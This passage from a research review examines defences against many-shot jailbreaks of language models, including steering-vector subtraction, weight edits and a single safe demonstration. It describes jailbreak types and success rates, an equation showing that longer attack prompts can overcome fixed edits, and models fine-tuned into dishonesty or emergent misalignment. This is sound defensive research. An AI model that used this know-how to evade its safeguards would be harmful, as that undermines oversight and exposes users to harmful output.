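This makes subtraction look more feasible, because a defender could in principle estimate the contribution of one harmful example and use it to estimate the contribution of many. But Wang and colleagues found that when some examples were ambiguous, attention shifted toward the ones that made the task clear, so an example's contribution depended on the others. A head's attention weights also add up to one, so 256 examples can't contribute 256 times as much as one. More examples can take attention away from the rest of the prompt and average out one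 another's peculiarities, but it isn't obvious that this would explain why harmful answers kept becoming more likely between 64 and 256 shots in Anthropic's experiments. Wang and colleagues' main experiments used 3, 5 or 10 examples of harmless tasks, with a preliminary check at 20 on two of those tasks.

Chen and colleagues' defence edits only the prompt, appending one fixed demonstration of safe behavior. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the many-shot attack's success rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 4.2%. The result suggests that the weights of the examples can be very uneven. If every example counted equally, one safe example could hardly outweigh dozens of harmful ones, so its content or its place at the end presumably gives it much more influence. The defence is also another baseline for any activation edit, and it takes little compute.

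Some tasks cannot be captured by a single vector. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma et al., 2026) compared naming capitals, which a model already knows how to do, with sorting strings by a length limit that it has to infer from the examples. For capitals, one averaged vector worked about as well as the examples. For sorting, it left the model near chance. The information was spread across the answer tokens of the examples, and the model recovered much of its accuracy only when the researchers copied the activations at those tokens. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina) studied 3,096 tasks and likewise found that complex ones rely on several vectors.

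Complying with harmful requests is probably more like naming capitals. A model could comply before post-training taught it to refuse, so the examples only have to restore an existing behavior. That makes a single vector plausible, but the capitals task was also the more redundant of the two. When Zheng and colleagues erased the activations at the answer tokens, accuracy held up until they had erased every one. If harmful examples are as redundant, an edit that neutralized 250 of 256 examples could still fail.

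### Subtracting a jailbreak vector

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) come closest to a working defence by subtraction in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They measured the effect of a jailbreak rather than the effect of examples. They took 282 harmful requests, wrote each one with and without a given jailbreak, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the instruction. To get the jailbreak vector, they subtracted the activations without the jailbreak from those with it and averaged the differences.

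Ball and colleagues then subtracted the vector at every token position in a middle layer (layer 14, 16 or 20, depending on model size). They scaled all vectors to the same length and included a random vector of that length as a control.

They tested each vector on 20 examples of each type of jailbreak, including the type it came from. They chose only examples that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate without steering was 100%. The table gives the average rate, in percent, after subtraction for a selection of vectors. Each row names the jailbreak that the vector came from.

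| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples in a structured data format | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| Role-play as an evil confidant | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| Request hidden among distractors | 1.9 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Request framed as an encyclopedia article | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Machine-generated nonsense suffix | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
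| Random vector | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

Even a vector from a suffix that no human can read also stopped jailbreaks that used role-play or encyclopedia articles. The random vector lowered the success rate too, partly by making some answers incoherent, but it was far less effective. Results were similar on three Llama models, which were harder to jailbreak and so left only 37 to 50 successful attacks to test. Subtracting jailbreak vectors reduced the success rate of those attacks to between 0% and about 18%, compared with 57–85% for the random vector.

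For most of the models, subtracting a jailbreak vector worked largely by restoring the model's representation of the request as harmful, which is close to refusal steering, rather than by removing a lesson. Ball and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless requests, and most jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from it. When they deleted the component along this direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test, the jailbreaks' average success rate rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B and from almost zero to 30% on Qwen, but barely changed on MPT.

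Subtraction lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by at most 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna models and MPT, at most 5 for the Llama models, and 16 for Qwen. Qwen was also the model on which subtraction had stopped nearly every attack. Because subtraction makes requests look more harmful, it may also make models refuse harmless requests more often, which MMLU does not measure.

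None of these experiments used a long context. The 26 jailbreak types excluded multi-turn attacks, and the type closest to many-shot jailbreaking used a few examples in a structured format. Ball and colleagues say that Anthropic's many-shot attack may work through a distinctly different process, and they leave it to future research. Ackerman and Panickssery's earlier attempt to steer against many-shot jailbreaks did use long prompts, but their vectors represented authorship.

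The missing experiment would not be hard to set up on an open model. A researcher could compute the jailbreak vector by taking the average activation for a request after 256 harmful examples and subtracting the average for the same request on its own. Harmless text of the same length as the examples could serve as a control.

### Subtracting from the weights

The name task vector originally referred to something else. In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues used it for a difference between two sets of weights:

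weight-space task vector = weights after fine-tuning − weights before

Adding this difference to a model strengthens the behavior taught by fine-tuning, and subtracting it weakens that behavior. Unlike an activation edit, the change is permanent and needs no extra step while the model runs. But it requires first fine-tuning a model to show the unwanted behavior.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, avoid the fine-tuning by converting a steering vector into a change of weights. For a weight matrix W and a steering direction s of length one, the subtracting version is

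W′ = W − α·s·rᵀ

where α sets the strength and the vector r depends on W and on the inputs that W usually receives. For an input z, the output then changes by −α(r·z)s. The push is always along s, as in ordinary steering, but its size depends on the input.

They tested this against ordinary steering and fine-tuned task vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using prompts that pushed the models to be evil, hallucinate or flatter the user. The table gives an AI judge's score for the trait, from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

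| Model and trait | No edit | Steering | Fine-tuned task vector | Training-free weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 3.1 |

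The training-free edit suppressed every trait more than steering did, mostly without much damage to general ability. MMLU scores stayed within about 2 points of the unedited model's, and the largest drop on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was about 6 points, when the edit suppressed hallucination in Qwen. The edit also worked better than steering when Perin and colleagues suppressed all three traits at once in Llama. Steering left a hallucination score of 56 and reduced the GSM8K score from 77 to 55, while the edit brought every trait score below 2 and kept GSM8K at 79.

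The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, because Perin and colleagues chose each method's settings for how well it added a trait while keeping answers coherent, then reversed the sign. Steering might have done better with a layer and strength chosen for suppression. But in a separate test on Llama, with the same layer and range of strengths for both methods, the weight edit still had the better trade-off between trait and MMLU score. One reason may be that the change it makes to activations depends on the input.

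These tests pressured the model with an instruction in the system prompt, not with hundreds of examples. A long context could also change the inputs z to the edited matrices, and so the size of the push. The same weight edit might therefore be stronger or weaker after 256 shots than after one.

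## Steering against a growing number of examples

An attacker can keep adding examples, and a defender can respond by steering more strongly. Bigelow and colleagues varied both at once and derived an equation that predicts how many examples it takes to overcome an edit of a given strength. According to the equation, subtracting a fixed vector delays the change in behavior but doesn't slow the accumulation of evidence that causes it, so a long enough context can still overcome the edit.

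### The experiment

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each built around a persona that the model does not normally adopt. Three of the personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and the other two held that morality is empty and that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement. The persona would answer yes to half of the questions and no to the other half, so a model that always said yes would match the persona 50% of the time.

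The context before the question contained 0 to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as the persona would. The researchers computed the steering vector by subtracting the average activation for answers that didn't fit the persona from the average for answers that did. They then added m times this vector at a single layer. The vector points toward the persona, so a defender would use a negative m. In a preliminary search, layer 12 worked best in Llama, and steering at most other layers had no clear effect.

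They tried 33 strengths from −10 to 10 and fitted their equation to the 29 between −3 and 3. Pairing those 29 with 25 different numbers of shots gave 725 combinations per persona. For each combination, they averaged the probability that the model assigned to the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples, each with a random final question.

Without steering, this probability rose slowly at first as the number of examples grew, then quickly, before levelling off near 100%. Steering moved the whole curve, and a negative m moved it to the right, so the model needed more examples before it switched.

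### Deriving the equation

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses about the assistant in the text: that it has the persona (c) or that it doesn't (c′). Bayes' rule splits the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, into two parts:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, or how strongly the model favors the persona before any context. The second is the evidence in the context x.

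An ideal reasoner would give every example the same weight, so the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of shots N. Language models gain less from each additional example, which is the pattern behind Anthropic's power law. Suppose the nth example contributes A·n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The total is then approximately

A·1^(−α) + A·2^(−α) + … + A·N^(−α) ≈ [A/(1 − α)]·N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

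where γ (gamma) stands for A/(1 − α). If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and 100 examples provide ten times as much evidence as one.

The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If the persona corresponds to a straight direction, a linear formula can read the log-odds from the activation h as w·h + k, where w is a list of weights and k is a constant. Adding m times the steering vector d changes the result to

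w·(h + m·d) + k = (w·h + k) + m(w·d)

Write a for w·d, and steering adds a·m to the log-odds. This term does not contain h, so the push is the same whatever the context says. A shift that ignores the context has the same effect as a different prior, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the prior. With b for the original prior log-odds, the full equation is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

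For a behavior that post-training suppressed, b is negative. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each combination of model and persona. They converted the log-odds z into a probability with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 50% at z = 0.

The model switches to the persona when the log-odds reach zero. Setting the equation to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

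N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This holds as long as a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the persona's answer is already the more likely one without any examples.

### A worked example

With the values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, invented for illustration, the log-odds are 2m − 4 + √N. Without steering, they reach zero at 16 shots. The table gives the probability of the persona's answer.

| Strength m | 16 shots | 64 shots | 100 shots | 256 shots | Crossover N* |
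|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 16 |
| −2 | 2% | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% | 64 |
| −3 | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 99.8% | 100 |
| −6 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% | 256 |

An edit of strength −3 lowers the log-odds by 6 at both 16 and 256 shots, but it is almost useless as a defence at 256. At 16 shots, it cuts the probability from 50% to 0.2%. By 256 shots, the evidence has raised the log-odds to 12, so the edit only lowers them to 6, and the probability falls from more than 99.9% to 99.8%.

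In the worked example, each further step in steering strength increases the number of shots the attacker needs by more than the last. Going from 0 to −1 adds 20 shots, the next step adds 28 and the one after that adds 36. But countering 256 shots takes a strength of −6, and in the real experiment the effect of steering stayed regular only up to about 3 in either direction for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas. For the other two, the limit was about 1.5. A defender limited to −1.5 in the worked example would move the crossover only from 16 shots to 49.

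### How well the equation predicts behavior

To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues repeatedly left out two or three neighboring strengths, fitted the four numbers to the rest, and predicted the results for the ones left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas. Many of the measured probabilities lie on the plateau near 100%, which any S-shaped curve would predict, so this correlation is weaker evidence for the equation than it appears. The crossover points are a harder test, and the correlation for them was 0.97.

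The results were similar on other models:

| Model | Correlation, all probabilities | Correlation, crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for probabilities was also 0.98. This model began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. If that holds generally, larger models are harder to defend, because fewer examples are enough to induce the behavior.

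The equation was less accurate for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science (0.87). It also worked on a task with three possible answers, in which examples taught the model to classify the sentiment of financial news using swapped labels (0.96). So the method isn't limited to yes-or-no questions, although the analysis still compares only two hypotheses, swapped labels and normal ones.

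Steering had no clear effect on one model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these personas nonlinearly, that their method of making vectors may have missed the right direction, or that the model may not represent the concept at all. In the equation, a would then be close to zero, and steering would not work at any strength. A defender therefore has to measure steering's effect on a particular model before relying on it.

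These correlations don't show how well the equation predicts behavior in longer contexts, because the researchers held out steering strengths rather than shot counts and never went above 128 shots. Applying the equation to 256 or 10,000 shots is extrapolation. But in the longest contexts tested, the model gave the persona's answer almost every time at every strength in the regular range. So 128 examples or fewer were enough to overcome the edit for these personas, which supports the pessimistic conclusion without relying on the equation.

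### Why a defender can't just steer harder

Beyond the regular range, Bigelow and colleagues found that behavior moved toward chance, with the model giving the persona's answer about 50% of the time, even in very long contexts. This drop from nearly 100% still left the model far from its normal behavior, because without steering or examples it rarely gave the persona's answer.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer an explanation for this breakdown. Before a model converts its final activation into words, it rescales the activation to a standard size. If the added vector is much longer than everything else in the activation, it makes up almost all of the rescaled result. They prove that, in the limit as the vector grows, the output no longer depends on the prompt. On a test where half the right answers are "yes", a model whose answer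 doesn't depend on the question matches the persona half the time, which is what Bigelow and colleagues observed.

More moderate steering also makes language models worse at predicting ordinary text. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the prediction error grows with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small. In tests on eleven language models, the error rose in a U shape on either side of zero and leveled off at very high strengths. They recommend first finding the strength at which output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a fixed limit. This gives a defender a maximum strength, which an attacker can overcome by adding enough examples.

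The return to chance under large negative edits, even in long contexts, suggests that the examples do more than move the activation along the steering direction. If 128 examples only moved it a long way in that direction, a large negative edit should be safer in a long context than in a short one, because it would bring a displaced activation back to normal instead of pushing a normal one out of range. The examples may act partly through other directions, or through later layers that read them again from the cache.

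Computing the vector from longer prompts did not solve the problem. In an exploratory test on Llama with the psychopathic persona, Bigelow and colleagues placed examples before the question when they computed the vector. A single example sharply changed the vector's direction and made it much longer. When they rescaled these vectors to the length of the original, which used no examples, steering had a weaker effect than with the original, although the effect recovered slightly as the number of examples grew. They have no explanation for this. The test does not show how a vector for the examples themselves would perform, because the prompts they compared contained the same examples and differed only in the final answer.

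### When a longer context wins

An attacker can overcome any permitted steering strength by adding enough examples if three premises hold: the defender can't increase the strength indefinitely, each edit lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount, and the evidence from the examples grows without limit. Side effects support the first premise, and the experiment supports the second up to 128 shots, but the third is the least certain.

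*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) reaches the same kind of conclusion without steering. Its theorem treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component, and assumes that their text is distinguishable. If the bad component has any probability, some prompt will make the model behave like it. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of one over that probability, so making the bad behavior a thousand times less likely adds only a fixed amount of text to the attack. Estimates for LLaMA models put this logarithm at 18 to 30 and the gain per adversarial sentence at 5 to 20. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly one to six sentences, before an allowance for how reliably the attack must work.

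A theorem by Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, seems to prove the opposite: that a large enough steering vector can secure an aligned answer against any attack. They measure behavior as B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. If B₀ is its value without steering and r is the strength, they show that

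B ≥ tanh(Δλ·r + arctanh(B₀))

Here Δ measures how well the edit separates aligned from misaligned answers in the final layer, and λ converts the strength into a change in that layer. Since arctanh(B₀) is half the log-odds of an aligned answer, the formula implies that steering raises those log-odds by at least 2Δλr. This is the same additive shift as a·m, but with the opposite sign because these log-odds are for aligned answers.

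The two theorems are compatible because the defender can choose a strength that defeats any given prompt, while the attacker can choose a prompt long enough to defeat any given strength. A company that applies a fixed edit to every conversation has already chosen its strength, so an attacker can respond with a longer prompt. The defender can't simply set the strength high enough for the longest possible prompt, because Wolf and colleagues also find that usefulness, measured as the probability of correct answers, falls with the square of the strength when the strength is small. Their guarantee for the defender also assumes that the edit still separates good answers from bad ones on the prompt in question, which an attacker would try to prevent.

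The number of examples (N) an attacker needs to overcome a fixed edit depends on how the evidence grows with N. In the worked example, the evidence grows with √N, and an edit of strength −3 moves the crossover from 16 examples to 100. With the same unsteered crossover of 16, the edit would move it only to 40 if every example counted equally, but to 1,024 if the evidence grew like the base-2 logarithm of N. If the evidence eventually levelled off, a strong enough fixed edit could hold against any number of examples.

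Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a law in which every example counts equally, apart from an overall efficiency factor. Anthropic's power law, extended to the point where the harmful answer is already likely, implies that the log-odds of that answer grow logarithmically if the law's floor K is zero and level off if K is positive. Arora and colleagues compared four curves, including their own and the power law, on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were nearly the same, between 0.160 and 0.168. Data of this kind cannot yet determine which form the growth takes, or how much protection a fixed edit would give at thousands of shots.

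A prompt of 128 short yes-or-no exchanges is only a few thousand tokens long, a small fraction of what current models accept. A context limit could block this attack only if it were much shorter.

The argument also applies only to an edit of fixed size. A defender could increase the strength as the context grows. From the same equation, the strength that keeps the log-odds at zero is

m = −(b + γN^(1−α))/a

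In the worked example, this is −14 for 1,024 shots, far outside the range in which the real edits worked. A cap would adjust the size of its edit automatically, but the breakdown in long contexts suggests that some of the examples' influence may not pass through the capped direction.

### Changing the prior or the learning

If fixed steering only changes the prior, a defense that reduced γ or raised α would be more valuable, because each additional example would have less effect. Ordinary post-training does not seem to do this. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, on tests that included many-shot jailbreaking with harmful requests. Instruction tuning lowered the prior for harmful behavior but did not stop the model from relearning it from examples. On this account, combining steering with post-training would lower the prior further but would not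 weaken the effect of each example.

Their experiments on small models trained from scratch are more encouraging. They taught each model five artificial languages and then trained it further to favor one. Light training mainly changed the prior. Enough training also lowered the probabilities the model assigned to text in the other languages, even after it had seen many examples of them, and larger models needed more training to reach this point. Similarly, Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning on many-shot attacks flattened the curve, whereas ordinary post-training had only shifted it. These results are a reason to prefer targeted training to a fixed edit against very long prompts, although training can also suppress more than intended. One common method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, lowered the small models' probabilities for the favored language too.

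Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models reason by Bayes' rule, because curves with no Bayesian interpretation fit about as well as the Bayesian ones. Similarly, the steering equation describes output probabilities accurately, but this doesn't mean that the model stores a prior that steering rewrites.

Shih and colleagues show how an edit can produce the desired output without rewriting the underlying state. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Then they changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, so it was using the edited representation in its later computation. In the version with the 80% result, a function vector also produced the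 desired next state in 64% of test cases, but only 6–13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the state. If steering against a persona works like this function vector, it influences the answer but leaves in place whatever the examples established.

### From averages to attacks

The equation describes averages over 100 random contexts, and Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits these better than individual results. This matters for security because an attacker can choose the prompts on which steering works worst. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that between 29% and 43% of test samples moved in the opposite direction to the one intended, depending on the type of prompt used to make the vector. On individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. For samples that move the wrong way, subtracting the persona vector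 would make the persona's answer more likely. So even if the average crossover is at 100 shots, the attack may succeed much earlier on some questions.

Steering may also weaken as the context grows, which would make the crossover come earlier. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a vector that makes the model put its answer in quotation marks. Ordinary steering worked in contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens. By 16,000 tokens, compliance under one of the methods had dropped by more than half, although the unsteered model could still find information in the text almost perfectly. In the equation, a would shrink with context length. Formatting is very different from a persona or a refusal, but the result is a reason not to assume that a·m stays constant over a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

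The experiment's largest gap is that it contains no harmful requests. The model answers personality questions with a single word, such as "yes", and has no option to refuse. Given a harmful request that calls for a long answer, an unsteered model may start to comply and then stop, while a steered one may start to refuse and then comply. The study also used only one method of making vectors, and another might have a larger effect or a wider regular range.

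Some evidence suggests that the S-shaped switch also occurs in open-ended answers. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless biographical facts about Hitler in question-and-answer form, without naming him. Llama 3.3 70B began to answer as Hitler at around six facts, and its curve fitted the belief-dynamics equation well. Its answers to unrelated questions became more harmful at the same time. GPT-4.1 also switched, but it levelled off at about 90%, and its answers to unrelated questions deteriorated much less.

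Berczi and colleagues did not test steering, but they found that adding examples to a context does not always change a model's behavior. Up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds produced essentially no change of persona, even though fine-tuning on these datasets had done so in earlier work. They suggest that the examples have to point to a character the model already knows well from training. A longer context can overcome a fixed edit only if the added examples provide more evidence for the unwanted behavior.

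## Many-shot attacks as temporary fine-tuning

Bigelow and colleagues' equation predicts when adding examples will change a model's behavior, but it doesn't explain what the examples do inside the model. One common explanation is that reading examples changes a model much as fine-tuning on them would, except that the change lasts only while the examples are in the context. Chen and colleagues apply this explanation to many-shot jailbreaking, which they call implicit malicious fine-tuning. They present their defense, a single refusal added to the prompt, as a training step in the opposite direction.

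If many-shot attacks act like temporary fine-tuning, methods that repair a harmfully fine-tuned model might also work against a hostile context. But the claim comes in several versions, and evidence for a weak version doesn't support a stronger one. The weakest version, which has been proved, is that a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of training on the examples it reads. Another is an algebraic identity that replaces the context with a change of weights that gives the same output for one query. A defender needs the stronger claim that in-context learning and fine-tuning change real language models in similar ways.

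### A training step inside an attention layer

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error on some examples, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) constructed an attention layer that makes the same prediction a model would make after one such step, without changing its own weights.

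Suppose the context contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to predict y for a new input x. A linear model predicts Wx, and its squared error on the examples is

L(W) = ½ Σ ‖yᵢ − Wxᵢ‖²

Starting from W = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η (eta) gives

W₁ = η Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

The prediction for the new input is then

W₁x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

An attention layer compares a query vector q, computed from the current token, with the key k of each earlier token, and uses the results to weight the values v. Real models pass these comparisons through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves the softmax out, so its output is simply

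Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

If each key is xᵢ, each value is ηyᵢ and the query is x, this expression equals W₁x. The derivation from zero weights follows *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), while von Oswald and colleagues' construction allows other starting weights.

For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.1. One step of gradient descent gives W₁ = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. The attention layer, with values of 0.2 and 0.4 and comparisons of 3 and 6, gives the same prediction, 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 3. The right answer is 6, so one step gets halfway there, and stacking more layers allows more steps.

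A model can learn this solution through training. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, and its error matched that of one gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* proves that such a layer can't do better than one gradient step on linear regression data.

Larger networks don't necessarily use the same method. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a standard transformer can also carry out a gradient step. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on regression problems. On noiseless data, its predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares, which calculates the best fit directly, and matched those of a single gradient step much less closely.

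All of these networks were trained only on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain a limited part of how transformers learn from context.

### Rewriting a context as a change of weights

The algebraic identity applies to a much wider range of models. After the attention part of a layer has gathered information from earlier tokens, the MLP multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Call the attention output a when the context is absent and a + δ when it is present. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked for the smallest change M to the weights that makes the model without the context behave as if it were there:

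(W + M)a = W(a + δ)

The solution is

M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

We can check this by multiplying M by a. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the result is Wδ, which is what was missing. M has rank one, so for any input it can only change the output along one direction, Wδ.

In a full layer, the residual stream also carries information around the attention part, so the replacement needs an extra vector as well as a matrix. Dherin and colleagues compare this vector to the function vectors that Hendel's and Todd's groups extracted. In a 10-layer transformer, the outputs with the replacement matched those with the context to about one part in a million.

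The equality is exact, but each query needs its own M. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, a is (2, 0) and the context adds δ = (0, 1). Then M adds half of the first coordinate to the second and gives the correct result, (2, 1). For another query with a = (1, 1) and the same δ, the correct result is (1, 2), but the same M gives (1, 1.5). Dherin and colleagues therefore conclude that, for transformers in general, no single fixed change of weights can represent a context exactly. However, they got a good approximation in a one-layer regression model by fitting one change to as many as 100 queries.

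In the example, subtracting δ from the activation would undo the context for both queries, because δ was the same for both. In a real model, δ also varies with the query, so a defence that subtracts a fixed vector can at best remove the part of δ that is common to all queries.

The identity holds for harmful, harmless and meaningless contexts alike, and even for a network with random weights, so it doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive weight changes, as the model reads each token, in the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additions can be written this way with a suitably chosen loss. Their evidence for a real resemblance comes from fine-tuning a regression transformer on the same examples it had seen in context. Both kinds of learning reduced the error in similar ways, and the two weight changes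 pointed in similar directions.

### Whether language models learn this way

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that a proof of what a transformer can do is not evidence of what language models do. Language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text, without being trained specifically on sequences of solved problems. The proofs also use unrealistic weights. For a model of LLaMA-7B's size, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse.

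Shen and colleagues also object that in-context learning is sensitive to the order of examples, whereas gradient descent on a batch gives the same result in any order. They put eight examples in ten orders and found that LLaMA-7B's predictions varied more in context than after fine-tuning, even with training methods that can depend on order. This rules out a match with batch training but not every version of the claim, because Akyürek and colleagues' construction processes one example at a time, and Dherin's M changes whenever a new order changes the attention output.

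Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning directly. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples in context, fine-tuned copies of it on the same examples, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. The two methods' predictions agreed less than those of two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy at sorting news stories by topic, and 512 examples raised this to 69%. But the fine-tuning went through the examples 200 times, while the theory concerns one step or a few, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. LLaMA's context window was also too short for hundreds of examples, so these results are weak evidence about the many-shot case.

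The main evidence in favor had come from Dai and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that fine-tuning and in-context learning shift the attention outputs of real language models in similar directions. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurement on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and added an untrained model, which cannot learn from context, as a control. Across five datasets, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.04–0.17 in the trained model and 0.04–0.18 in the untrained one. A second measure, based on attention patterns, gave the hypothesis more support, with the trained model scoring higher on three of the five datasets, once by 0.31 to 0.05.

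Deutch and colleagues point to a structural reason for the poor match. In-context learning can change a layer's output only through what earlier layers have computed. In fine-tuning, a layer's update also depends on the layers after it, because the error is passed backward from the end of the network. When they tried a form of gradient descent that updates each layer without using the later ones, the average similarity on six datasets rose from 0.10 to 0.17, still far from the 1 that identical directions would give.

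Other results also suggest that the resemblance is loose. *IA2* (2025) reports that aligning a model's activations with those it has during in-context learning improves fine-tuning, which would help little if fine-tuning already produced those activations. In Berczi and colleagues' persona tests, some datasets changed a model's persona through fine-tuning but not in context. The Bayesian account behind the steering equation also fits the effect of added examples without assuming that the weights change.

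### An honesty direction that still works after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and a hostile context could work differently and still shift a model's activations in the same direction, which is all an activation edit would need. The best evidence here comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), which used prompts to find an honesty direction and then applied it to a model that fine-tuning had made dishonest.

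To find the direction, they prompted Llama-3.3-70B with 50 scenarios in which it had made a specific mistake and a user asked about it. One version of the instructions told the model to report truthfully, and the other told it to deflect. They then trained a simple classifier on the resulting activations and took the direction from it.

They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on topics unrelated to the training data. They reused the same direction without recomputing it and applied two edits that act only when an activation's component along that direction is too low. One moves the component to a target value, and the other reflects it across a threshold. The table gives scores on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and on separate questions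 that measure broader misalignment.

| Model | MASK honesty (%) | Misaligned answers (%) | Average alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 46.2 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuned, moved to target | 79.4 | 24.2 | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned, reflected | 74.6 | 20.8 | 60.6 |

The direction still controls honesty after fine-tuning, and Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate it. A defender could therefore compute a direction on a trusted model and keep using it on later versions.

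These results don't show that the prompts and the fine-tuning caused dishonesty in the same way. The edits made the fine-tuned model more honest than the original, so they did more than reverse the damage. In a separate test on the original model, the edits raised the MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%, almost the same as the edited fine-tuned model's scores. An edit that increases honesty from any starting point would give these results even if fine-tuning had acted along a different direction. The edits also reduced the broader misalignment much less, leaving about a fifth to a quarter of the answers misaligned.

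The experiment also did not involve learning from examples, since the prompts used to derive the vector contained instructions. A closer comparison would apply the same vector to a model that had become dishonest after reading hundreds of dishonest answers.

Examples in context can produce emergent misalignment too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) kept a set of harmful answers fixed and presented them to the model as demonstrations to continue, as evidence, as the assistant's own history or as tool output. On one susceptible Gemini model, presenting the answers as demonstrations raised the rate of misaligned replies to unrelated questions by 30 to 32 percentage points. Harmful content was necessary for this effect but not sufficient, and the effect varied between models.

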